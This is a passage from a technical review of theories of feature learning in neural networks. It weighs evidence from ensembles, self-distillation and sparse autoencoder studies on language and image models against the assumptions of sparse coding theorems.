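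Across six networks on CIFAR-100, distillation achieved 40% to 84% of the ensemble's gain, although in theory it should achieve nearly all of it. Self-distillation achieved 66% to 93% of the gain from distillation, whereas the theorem for two features per class predicts about half. The model can fit this result if classes have more than two features. If one network learns a share p of the useful features, a second network learns roughly the same share of the features the first one missed, so self-distillation should achieve a share p of the possible gain. On this reading, a single network already learns most of the useful features.

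An ensemble of distilled networks should gain almost nothing, because each student should already have learned every feature. In these experiments, averaging ten distilled networks still added 0.7 to 2.1 points on CIFAR-100, a quarter to a half of what the ordinary ensembles gained. The students therefore had more in common than the original networks but were not interchangeable.

### Other reasons why ensembles might help

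Allen-Zhu and Li reject the traditional explanation, that averaging cancels random errors, partly because networks from different random starts have almost the same test accuracy, with standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.43 points on CIFAR-100. But networks can have nearly equal accuracy and still make many random errors that averaging removes. If a network misclassified each of 10,000 test images independently with probability 24%, the standard deviation of its accuracy would be only about 0.43 points.

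The lack of an ensemble gain on Gaussian-like data is a better argument against this explanation, because the networks' accuracies varied more there, typically by 0.5 to 1 point, and the result held even when 10% of the labels were wrong. However, Allen-Zhu and Li compared each ensemble with the best of ten single networks, not with the average. The best of ten is usually about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so this comparison could hide a gain of 0.8 to 1.5 points. Gains as large as those on CIFAR-100 (3 to 5 points) would still be visible, but gains as small as those on CIFAR-10 (0.5 to 1.3 points) might not be.

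Allen-Zhu and Li trained their image networks with random crops and Cutout. According to a later theorem by Li and colleagues, both methods make a single network learn all the features of a class, provided that the augmentation sometimes hides one feature. Ensembles should then have added little, but they still helped. Either these methods rarely hide whole features in real photographs, or much of the ensemble's gain does not come from features that single networks missed.

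Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for multiple views more directly. They froze the lower layers of a trained ResNet-28-2, divided the 64 channels of an intermediate layer into eight groups, and trained new upper layers on each group separately. The average accuracy of the individual networks fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, but ensemble accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. They take this as strong evidence that the channels contain several views and that the ensemble collects them.

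But the eight networks together still saw all 64 channels. In another version, every network received the same eight channels, each the average of eight original ones. Single networks did about as well as before, at 68.9%, but the ensemble reached only 72.9%. These results show that different channels contain complementary information, but not that this information consists of separate features, each sufficient to recognise the class. In the widest network, one eighth of the channels gave 80.1% accuracy, compared with 81.2% for all of them. This could happen without multiple views if many channels were near-copies of one another.

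### Repeated self-distillation

*Revisiting Self-Distillation* (Pham, Cho and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct outside test of the multi-view explanation. It first checked whether self-distillation helps only weak networks, and found that it helps stronger ones too. Its ResNet-18 teacher reached 76.30% accuracy on CIFAR-100, more than the deeper ResNet-34 above, and the student reached 77.73%. With Cutout and AutoAugment, which applies a learned mix of image changes, the teacher reached 78.22% and the student 80.71%, so the student's gain over the teacher grew from 1.4 to 2.5 points. If augmentation had already taught the teacher most of the missing views, the gain should have shrunk.

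They then repeated the procedure on CIFAR-10, using each student as the next teacher. In the multi-view account, each student learns its teacher's features and adds some of its own, so accuracy should keep rising, but in most of their settings it did not. For a ResNet-18 without the extra augmentation, the original network averaged 95.57%, and the students in successive rounds averaged 95.80%, 95.58% and 95.62%.

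The absence of further gains is not strong evidence by itself. With two features per class, each round should remove half of the remaining errors from missing views. The first gain was about 0.2 points, so the second should be about 0.1, and the standard deviation between runs was often that large. But the second student fell back to the original accuracy, which would not happen if it had kept its teacher's features. The results were similar when Pham and colleagues gave the true labels more weight in training. With augmentation, accuracy rose in every round in two of the three settings, in one case from 97.15% to 97.24%, 97.39% and 97.44%, so the evidence is mixed.

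Pham and colleagues also found that an ensemble of independently trained networks beats an average of the successive students. In the idealised theory the two would cover the same features, so the gap probably means that later students learn few new ones. Consistent with this, the outputs of student and teacher became more similar with each round.

They propose instead that self-distillation finds *flatter minima*, meaning weights around which the loss rises only slowly. They measured flatness from the second derivatives of the loss, and on CIFAR-10 the first student was flatter than its teacher. But flatness does not track accuracy well in their own data:

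- On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the first student was the most accurate network (95.94%, compared with 95.23% for the teacher) but slightly less flat than the teacher.
- On CIFAR-10, the students were flatter than a network trained with a method designed to find flat minima, but without augmentation that network was more accurate than all of them.
- Teachers trained with augmentation were less flat than those trained without it, but more accurate.

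The multi-view account therefore has trouble with repeated distillation, but flat minima do not replace it.

### Sparser firing in contrastive networks

Wen and Li argue that augmentation must decouple the dense noise in the two copies of an input, and they treat a photograph's overall colour as part of that noise. Colour distortion should therefore make neurons respond to fewer images. When they added colour distortion to the training of AlexNet on CIFAR-10, neurons in the second to fifth layers became active on fewer images. In networks trained with labels, neurons fired sparsely with or without colour distortion.

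Networks trained without augmentation still moved far from their random initial weights, but the features they learned looked meaningless, as the theory predicts. In a two-dimensional map of a Wide-ResNet's representations, the images separated into clear clusters only with sufficiently strong augmentation.

However, sparser firing does not imply that neurons learned atoms. A neuron that detects a general colour cast responds to more images than one that detects a particular edge or shape, so any change that reduces the network's use of colour could make firing sparser, whether or not photographs are sparse sums of atoms. A neuron could also respond to few images while detecting a blend of features that usually appear together. And the dense mixtures in the supervised theory are so small on ordinary images that they would hardly affect how often a neuron is active.

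Wen and Li found that supervised and contrastive networks learned similar shape features, but that the supervised ones had many more colour features. Only the contrastive networks were trained with colour distortion, so the difference may come from the augmentation and not from the use of labels. The finding is also hard to reconcile with a simple link between colour and dense firing, because supervised networks kept their colour features and supervised AlexNets fired sparsely.

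## Whether real data and activations meet the assumptions

The image networks behaved roughly as the theorems predict, but other accounts also explain much of this behaviour, so checking the assumptions themselves is a more direct test. Since the atoms of a language model are unknown, researchers mostly measure the latents of sparse autoencoders instead. How often these latents activate and how much they overlap depend on the autoencoder's design as well as on the model.

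*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) weakens several of the assumptions at once, and *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea of a feature to several dimensions.

| Assumption | Proofs that need it | Who has relaxed it | Measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs are linear sums of atoms | Nearly all | Zhou and Klindt, for optimal classifiers | Autoencoders leave an error that persists as they grow |
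| Atoms are orthogonal or incoherent | Allen-Zhu and Li, Wen and Li (orthogonal); Chen and colleagues (incoherent) | Nelson and colleagues, who need it only for atoms that the data combine | Learned atoms overlap more than random ones |
| No more atoms than neurons | Allen-Zhu and Li, Wen and Li, Chen and colleagues | Peng and colleagues, for the most common atoms | The number of atoms is unknown |
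| Atoms are independent or rarely occur together | Allen-Zhu and Li, Wen and Li (independent); Chen and colleagues (rarely together) | Peng and colleagues, Nelson and colleagues | Over 100,000 parent–child pairs of latents in one autoencoder |
| Atoms are similarly frequent | Allen-Zhu and Li, Wen and Li, Chen and colleagues | Liao and colleagues, Peng and colleagues | Some latents are active on 30–40% of tokens |
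| Few atoms are active | Allen-Zhu and Li (below √d), Chen and colleagues (a fixed number) | Hillar and Sommer, for uniqueness only | Autoencoders often use more than √d latents per input |
| Features are one-dimensional | All | Engels and colleagues, without a recovery proof | Circles for days, months and years |
| The network has two layers | Allen-Zhu and Li, Wen and Li | Tian (deep linear networks), Liao and colleagues (simplified attention) | False for language models, true for standard autoencoders |
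| Biases follow a rule set by hand | Allen-Zhu and Li, Wen and Li, Chen and colleagues | Xing and colleagues, who assume only a suitable range | Neurons in an image network became sparser during ordinary training |

### The error that autoencoders leave

If activations were exact sums of a few atoms from a finite dictionary, a large enough autoencoder with a good enough encoder could reconstruct them almost perfectly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that the reconstruction error instead falls towards a nonzero constant as autoencoders grow. They speculated that this remaining error comes from parts of the activations with denser structure, such as Gaussian noise.

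Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split this error into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation and a remainder. They fitted the best linear map from activation to error vector for each autoencoder, using about 247,000 activations from each of three language models (two versions of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B). On held-out activations, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder. Atoms that the autoencoder has not yet learned would produce linearly predictable error, because they are still present in the activation and a linear map can read them out.

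The rest of the error, which is nonlinear, is a bigger problem for the sparse coding model. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, it stayed about the same size when the autoencoders grew by orders of magnitude and the number of active latents was held fixed. Autoencoders trained only on this nonlinear part reconstructed their inputs less accurately and found less interpretable latents than autoencoders trained on the linear part. Searching for a better code for each input reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, so the weak encoder is not its main cause.

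A later comparison by Nelson and colleagues also suggests that real activations differ from simple synthetic data. They trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active, on noiseless sums of random atoms in 768 dimensions and on activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model whose layers also have 768 dimensions. For inputs of length 1, an encoder that refines its code in five steps cut the squared error from 0.318 to 0.001 on the synthetic data, but only from 0.179 to 0.148 on Pythia's activations. Pythia's activations are therefore probably not sums of 40 atoms from a well-separated dictionary of 4,096. They could still be sums of more atoms, or of atoms from a larger dictionary. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training failed to find a good solution.

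The uniqueness results of Hillar and Sommer and of Chen and colleagues assume exact sums, so an unexplained part of the data or activations is a problem for them. It matters less for the theorems of Allen-Zhu and Li and of Wen and Li, which allow heavy noise spread over all directions.

### How much learned atoms overlap

Nelson and colleagues also measured how far learned atoms are from perpendicular. For each input, they took the 80 latents with the largest readings, twice the number active, then summed each atom's squared cosine similarities with the other 79 and averaged the sums. The average would be 79/768, or 0.10, for random directions in 768 dimensions. It was 0.18 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia and 0.16 for those on the image network DINOv2. The typical cosine similarity between two of the 80 atoms is therefore about 0.05, compared with 0.04 for random directions.

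This overlap is mild, but the resulting guarantee is loose. A standard formula for random matrices gives a restricted isometry constant δ of about 0.75, which is large, even for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions.

A low overlap score for learned atoms also does not show that the true atoms are nearly perpendicular, because a standard autoencoder can learn atoms that overlap less than the true ones. Nelson and colleagues generated data from a second set of atoms, which overlapped because they were clustered. On these data, the TopK autoencoder's atoms scored only 0.12, with a reconstruction error of 0.357. The autoencoder with the five-step encoder reconstructed the data better, with an error of 0.040, and its atoms scored 0.23.

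### Weekdays on a circle

Engels and colleagues call a feature with several dimensions *irreducible* if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might form a reducible feature because they could vary independently. A set of dog breeds would be reducible because only one breed applies at a time.

They searched for irreducible features by grouping an autoencoder's latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and scored the shape of the cloud of points. Among 1,000 groups from the language model GPT-2, those for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and each formed a circle in calendar order.

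The larger models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to calculate. Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Engels and colleagues moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set everything else in the activation to its average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

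If the seven weekdays are represented by equally spaced directions in a plane, neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.62. Chen and colleagues require similarities close to zero. A dictionary with one atom per weekday also fails the spark condition if two atoms may be active at once, as does any dictionary with three atoms in a plane. Nelson and colleagues' weaker condition still applies to two inputs that mention different days, but δ must be at least 0.62 if the days are neighbours.

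Whether the weekdays are better described as seven atoms or as one two-dimensional feature depends partly on whether the activations between them represent intermediate times. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday, which suggests a continuous circle of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In Llama 3.1 8B, naming a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", had effects of similar size.

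They then changed the activation and recorded the hour the model predicted for an event such as a train's departure. Moving the activation halfway towards a neighbouring day along the circle changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between early and late times, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Expressions of uncertainty, such as "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved activations towards the centre of the circle but hardly around it.

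They also studied weekdays at the end of about 33,000 short excerpts from web pages. The activations for any one weekday varied widely, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. But when they replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, the excerpt's seven points mostly shifted together. Subtracting each excerpt's average over its seven versions reduced the spread to 0.23, which removed about seven eighths of the variance. The activation is therefore close to a vector for the context plus a vector for the weekday, as a linear sum of atoms would be.

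These results favour seven separate states, which fit sparse coding better than a continuous circle. The seven directions still overlap, however. Gupta and colleagues also note that weekdays are discrete, so continuous concepts such as colour may behave differently.

It is unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, and could not tell whether few exist or their search missed others. Peng and colleagues argue that curved shapes can fit the sparse coding model, because ordinary atoms with correlated strengths can produce them. They report that small sets of latents reproduce such shapes for dates and colours.

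### Very common features and features that occur together

In autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the most common latents mostly track position in the text. One is stronger later in the text and is active on about 40% of tokens. Another is stronger earlier in the text and is active on about 35%, and a third, linked to the first token, is active on about 30%. By comparison, an average latent in an autoencoder with 4,096 latents and 40 active is active on 1% of tokens. Even a twofold difference in frequency made the bound of Liao and colleagues useless in practice.

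Gao and colleagues also found pairs of dense latents (latents that are active very often) that point in nearly opposite directions, and suspected that optimisation had failed. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents are accidents of training by removing their directions from the activations and training new autoencoders on what remained. Few new dense latents appeared, which suggests that the original ones reflected something in the activations. Each dense latent may still not be a separate feature, since two opposite latents may together represent a single direction.

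A common latent also breaks the condition on co-occurrence. If a latent is active on 40% of tokens, independently of everything else, it is also active on 40% of the tokens where any other feature appears. Chen and colleagues' limit on this fraction is 1.6% for 4,096 atoms. They represent the inputs as points in a graph and join two inputs whenever they share a feature. The inputs that contain a given atom then form a cluster, and recovery requires few links between clusters. A feature present in 40% of the inputs links a large part of every cluster to every other.

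Measured co-occurrence also depends on the autoencoder. In a BatchTopK autoencoder, whether a latent is active on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch, so the counts change from batch to batch. *MetaSAEs* (2026) avoids this by giving each latent a fixed threshold, calibrated on 5 million tokens so that the latent fires about as often as before. But average co-occurrence over all pairs would be a poor test of Chen and colleagues' condition, which limits the worst pair.

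Pairs of parent and child features can exceed the assumed limit on co-occurrence. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 such pairs, including "Music" and "Jazz", in one autoencoder with 131,072 latents. A child by definition appears almost only with its parent, so its co-occurrence with the parent is close to 1, while the limit for that many atoms is 0.0028.

### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues ask what an autoencoder recovers when it has fewer latents than there are atoms. They assume every activation is an exact sum of at most K atoms with non-negative strengths, and that decoding never shrinks the difference between two sparse codes by more than a fixed factor. Their Theorem 1 shows that if the data contain all combinations of K atoms at varied strengths, a smaller dictionary must use at least 2K of its atoms on some input.

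Theorem 2 covers dictionaries that are too small. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common ones. A dictionary with m atoms whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C does not depend on m or on the total number of atoms. No atom may accompany another every time, but it may do so in any fixed share of cases below 100%. This is a far weaker condition than that of Chen and colleagues.

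The example of a tree beside a sidewalk shows why a small dictionary should keep common atoms. If the dictionary saves space by using a single "sidewalk-tree" atom because the two usually appear together, describing a tree on its own takes two atoms, "sidewalk-tree" and "no-sidewalk", instead of just "tree".

The guarantee is numerically weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the theorem covers about √(m/C) atoms. With C = 1, that is 64 atoms in a dictionary of 4,096. The theorem also applies to any dictionary with low enough error, but does not show whether gradient descent finds one.

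Theorem 3 extends the result to families of one parent and two children, but it recovers only when the features are active, not their directions. Suppose an input contains "music" at strength 2 and "jazz" at strength 1. Then

2M_music + M_jazz = 3M_music + (M_jazz − M_music).

Both versions activate the same two features, but the second has a different atom for jazz. If the original atoms are perpendicular, the new one has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with M_jazz. The data therefore do not determine the child's direction, and recovering the true atom is impossible.

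Peng and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts and counted two latents as matching if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

- *Latents should persist as autoencoders grow.* Of the latents in autoencoders with 4,096, 73% in the Gemini model and 69% in the Nemotron model had a match in every larger autoencoder.
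- *Autoencoders trained on different data should share latents.* Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of data sets. For principal components, the figure was at most 15% and mostly close to zero.
- *Large autoencoders should find both parents and children.* On three labelled hierarchies (word prefixes, places and species), average detection was best at every level with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

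In the prefix data, an autoencoder with 512 latents had one latent that detected nearly all words beginning with "a". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent still detected all the words beginning with "ah" but only 24% of those beginning with "ab". With 131,072, a latent again detected at least 93% of each group that Peng and colleagues list. The smaller autoencoders also had fewer active latents, and the dip at 2,048 disappeared when all the autoencoders had as many active latents as the largest. The number of active latents explains the dip at least as well as dictionary size does, which agrees with the simulations of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

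These experiments support the theory but test it only loosely. The theorem gives no value for C, so it predicts no particular share of persistent latents. A cosine similarity of 0.7 also allows quite different directions to match, and the merged latent in the simulation of feature absorption would count as a match with a similarity of 0.71. Principal components are an easy baseline to beat because they must be perpendicular. Peng and colleagues name the internal activations of language models as the natural next test. On those activations, Engels, Smith and Tegmark found an error that does not shrink.

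### Which failures change the result

Some assumptions, such as the exactly perpendicular atoms of Allen-Zhu and Li and the enormous width in Chen and colleagues' theorem, mainly make the proofs easier. The two-layer assumption is accurate for a standard sparse autoencoder, whose designer can also set its biases by any rule.

Biases matter more in a classifier, because neurons with their own biases can still learn averages of features, as *Feature Averaging* proves. Xing and colleagues need no bias schedule, but they still require every threshold to be high enough to block noise and low enough to let an active atom through. So the proofs do not show that an ordinary classifier would separate its features.

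The simulations with planted features showed that co-occurrence, frequency and the number of active features also change what training finds. The number of features active in real models is also uncertain. Allen-Zhu and Li's proofs keep it below √d, which is 28 for Pythia's 768 dimensions and 55 for the Gemini model's 3,072. The autoencoders above used 40 and up to 128 active features. Researchers chose these values, so the values don't measure how many features are active, but they suggest that reconstruction benefits from more than the proofs allow.

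Defenders of the simplified models can reply that a theorem works like a controlled experiment. Perpendicular atoms, for example, rule out overlap between atoms as the cause of the dense mixture, which realistic data could not do. Wen and Li's model similarly isolates the effect of masking. If a behavior of gradient descent appears even on clean data, the complications of real data are not needed to produce it.

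This is a good defence of the theorems as explanations of how something can happen. It does not show that the same mechanism is the main cause in a real network, where overlapping features could also cause fragility. It also gives little support for treating a particular latent as a real feature, because that requires the assumptions to hold in the model being studied. Peng and colleagues' approach helps more here because their predictions could have failed. Larger autoencoders could have replaced general latents with increasingly specific ones, as *k*-means clustering did when given more clusters.

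## Tests of sparse autoencoder features in language models

The atoms of a language model are unknown, but if an autoencoder's latents were the true features, they should pass four tests:

- *Different random starts.* Two training runs should find the same latents. If they don't, either the activations have several equally good sparse decompositions or training often misses the right one.
- *Different dictionary sizes.* A larger autoencoder should keep the latents of a smaller one and add new ones. A failure again points to uniqueness or to training.
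- *Random baselines.* Learned latents should do much better than random ones. This mainly tests whether training succeeded, but experiments that edit the model's activations also test whether the model uses the directions.
- *Untrained networks.* An autoencoder should not do equally well on a network with random weights, which has no learned features to use.

### Different random starts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on the output of a block of neurons in Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. They then paired the latents of the two runs to maximize their average similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both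 times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

By this measure, 42% of the latents were shared. This is far above chance, since the best of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.15. But most of the dictionary depended on the random start. Across nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Two runs on the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents each, shared 30%.

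Overlap between runs fell when the autoencoders had more latents or more latents active at once, and rose with longer training. ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. The most frequently active latents recurred in every run, while the least frequently active did not recur in any other run. This pattern fits the simulations in which autoencoders learned mainly common features.

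Some of the unshared latents still had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the latent was active. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences in features between training runs to the many local optima of the training loss, which would make the differences a failure of training. But runs would also learn different features if several dictionaries fitted the activations equally well, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

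Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, present evidence that uniqueness is part of the problem. They estimated the probability that each latent would reappear in another run, across several models, layers, dictionary sizes and types of autoencoder. Stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Each unstable latent had little effect on its own, and these latents responded mostly to rare surface patterns in the text.

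They also planted features that together occupied a low-dimensional subspace. The autoencoders found the same subspace each time but divided it into different latents. This resembles the rotated Gaussian codes, where the data determine a plane but not the axes within it. An unstable latent may therefore reflect real structure in the activations even if its direction is arbitrary.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. Latents that match across these autoencoders may do so partly because of the shared seed, so their agreement can be misleading.

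### Autoencoders designed to be more consistent

Chen and colleagues tested Group Bias Adaptation, their theory-based training method, on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained autoencoders with about 66,000 latents on 100 million tokens from GitHub or Wikipedia. At the same share of active latents, the method's reconstruction error was about equal to TopK's and clearly lower than that of autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty.

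The evidence on consistency is narrower. It comes from three runs on one layer and covers only the top 0.3% (about 200) or 0.05% (about 33) of latents, ranked by their largest activation or by how far that activation stood out from the latent's usual values. Group Bias Adaptation was more consistent than TopK, but it was more consistent than the sparsity penalty in only one of the four comparisons, the one among the 33 latents with the largest activations.

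The ranking also casts doubt on consistency as a measure of recovery. TopK was the least consistent method on Qwen, yet it was the best at recovering planted features in the simulations of Korznikov and colleagues. In Plascencia's simulations, autoencoders with a sparsity penalty never recovered the full dictionary.

Nelson and colleagues measured how well separate runs of each of four designs agreed on Pythia-160M. The table gives the average over pairs of runs. The column on active latents converts their overlap score into an approximate number.

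| Autoencoder | Squared error | Similarity of matched atoms | Active latents in common, of 40 | Accuracy at detecting concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 23 | 0.909 |
| TopK with signed activations | 0.177 | 0.873 | 31 | 0.906 |
| The same, with a penalty on overlapping atoms | 0.179 | 0.858 | 28 | 0.907 |
| The same, with a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 22 | 0.908 |

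Signed activations increased agreement the most. The penalty on overlapping atoms, which comes directly from the theory, reduced agreement on Pythia but increased the number of shared active latents on the image network DINOv2.

The five-step encoder's results are the hardest to reconcile with the theorem. The encoder had a lower error than TopK and its atoms overlapped less, so its codes should have been more reproducible, but they were slightly less so. On synthetic data with independent random atoms, separate runs of the same design agreed almost perfectly. Nelson and colleagues again attribute the discrepancy to optimisation. The theorem also requires a low error, and 0.148 for inputs of length 1 may not be low enough.

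They also replaced each encoder with a search for the best sparse code, keeping the learned dictionary. On Pythia, this made the codes of different runs agree less for every design. A weak encoder is therefore probably not the main reason for the disagreement.

### Larger dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues moved latents between autoencoders of different sizes, a method they call *stitching*. They used eight autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope.

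If adding a latent from the larger autoencoder lowers the smaller one's reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller one lacked. If the error rises, the smaller autoencoder already represented that information, and the combination now includes it twice. In GPT-2, latents whose similarity to every latent in the smaller autoencoder was below 0.7 tended to lower the error, and more similar ones tended to raise it.

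The new information in the larger autoencoder is compatible with its latents being true features, since the theory of Peng and colleagues predicts that larger dictionaries add rarer atoms. The overlapping latents are more of a problem because some of them resembled several of the smaller autoencoder's latents at once, as if the larger autoencoder had combined them.

Suppose each input shows one of three shapes in one of three colours. Six latents can represent these inputs, one for each shape and one for each colour, with two active per input. An autoencoder with nine latents can learn one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active per input. A sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, although the individual shapes and colours are the simpler features.

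Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. The second autoencoder split a latent for "Einstein" into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that latents in large autoencoders are often not basic units, and that the choice of dictionary size is subjective.

However, a latent's direction can contain "scientist" even if the latent detects Einstein correctly. The hierarchical theorem of Peng and colleagues allows this, since it does not fix the direction of a feature that appears only with another. The second autoencoder receives only the directions, so it cannot distinguish this case from a latent that merges several features.

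Peng and colleagues describe the latents of small autoencoders as combinations of those in large ones. In their text-embedding models, one latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responded both to mathematical transformations and to the Transformers franchise, while a dictionary of 131,072 had separate latents for the two. This analysis assumes that the largest dictionary is close to the true one, which is disputed.

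The difference between Peng and colleagues' results and the GPT-2 results may come from the number of active latents. Peng and colleagues raised this number from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew, while the larger autoencoders in the GPT-2 experiments used fewer active latents for the same information, which encourages merging. Most latents in Peng and colleagues' 4,096-latent dictionaries persisted at every larger size, so changes with size do not always mean that training failed, at least in embedding models.

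### Random directions and random detectors

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions that had some parameters kept at or near their random starting values. They trained on 500 million tokens, using 73,728 latents and one layer of Gemma 2 2B. One baseline freezes the decoder directions and trains the encoder. A second, called *soft-frozen*, lets each decoder direction move only while its cosine similarity with its random starting direction is at least 0.8. A third freezes the encoder directions, which determine when a latent is active, and trains the decoder and the thresholds.

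They report that the baselines matched the trained autoencoders on three tests:

- *Interpretability* (0.87 against 0.90). One language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate it.
- *Sparse probing* (0.69 against 0.72). The test picks the single latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, and measures its accuracy.
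- *Causal editing* (0.73 against 0.72). The test replaces selected latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", for example, and checks that the model changes the country but not other facts.

These figures come from different baselines. The table shows the results with 160 active latents, averaged over three runs of the BatchTopK type.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
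| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. An autoencoder with a frozen decoder may therefore score well because its trained encoder has learned useful detectors, so the frozen encoder is the better control for these two tests. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, whereas the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. The frozen encoder's probing accuracy was 0.638, compared with 0.721 for the trained autoencoder. Since chance is 0.5, random detectors achieved about 60% of the trained autoencoder's gain over chance. With 73,728 candidate latents for each concept, some will fit by luck.

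The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing would get about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is barely better than that. The soft-frozen decoder matches full training, but its directions can still change a lot during training. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn 37 degrees towards it within the limit and reach a similarity of 0.6, whereas random directions in this layer have a similarity of about 0.02.

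A stricter limit of 0.95 would allow a similarity of only about 0.3 with that feature, yet the editing score was still 0.681. This is better evidence for Korznikov and colleagues' argument. The test also learns which latents to swap, so it can produce a successful edit by combining many directions that are not individually features. A high score shows that the selected latents together affect the output, but not that the model uses each one.

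In two other settings, a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so those comparisons are uninformative. Across all settings, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. So "matched" is too strong, but the gaps are small enough that a good score on these tests is weak evidence of recovery.

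Korznikov and colleagues suspect that autoencoders train partly in the lazy regime. In one run, the autoencoder explained 80% of the variance after 5% of training, when most decoder directions were still close to their random starting points, and 86% at the end. But not all latents can still be close to their starting points at the end of training. If two latents with unrelated starting points reach a similarity of 0.7 because both moved towards the same direction in the data, each has a similarity of only about 0.55 with its own starting point. The latents that Paulo and Belrose found in several runs must therefore have moved far, but the unshared ones may have moved less.

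### Untrained transformers

Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap and co-authors, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, as evidence that autoencoders find features in networks with no learned structure. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models, and a randomly initialized one has not been trained.

An untrained transformer typically gives each token its own random vector, and later layers add random transformations of the current and earlier tokens. Its activations may therefore be close to a sparse sum of nearly perpendicular atoms, as the recovery theorems assume. A latent that responds to one word could then correctly recover an atom, but that atom would come from the text and the random weights, not from anything the network learned.

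This test matters for claims about whether the model uses a latent, because an interpretable latent in a trained model may describe the input without describing any computation the model has learned. Researchers can address this problem by comparing the two networks' latents and checking whether changing a latent affects the trained model's output in the expected way. The test has little bearing on whether the decomposition is unique or whether training the autoencoder succeeds.

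### Useful latents need not be unique

Paulo and Belrose propose treating an autoencoder as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. Nelson and colleagues' results support this approach for detecting concepts. Their four designs had almost the same accuracy (0.906 to 0.909), although they differed considerably in how well their runs agreed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) makes the same distinction in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

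A researcher can check on labelled examples whether a latent detects a particular concept, and can test directly whether changing the latent steers the model. Neither test depends on whether another run would find the same latent. Korznikov and colleagues object that researchers label and change latents one at a time, which assumes that each latent has its own meaning. If only groups of latents have stable meanings, an individual label may be misleading even when the group is useful.

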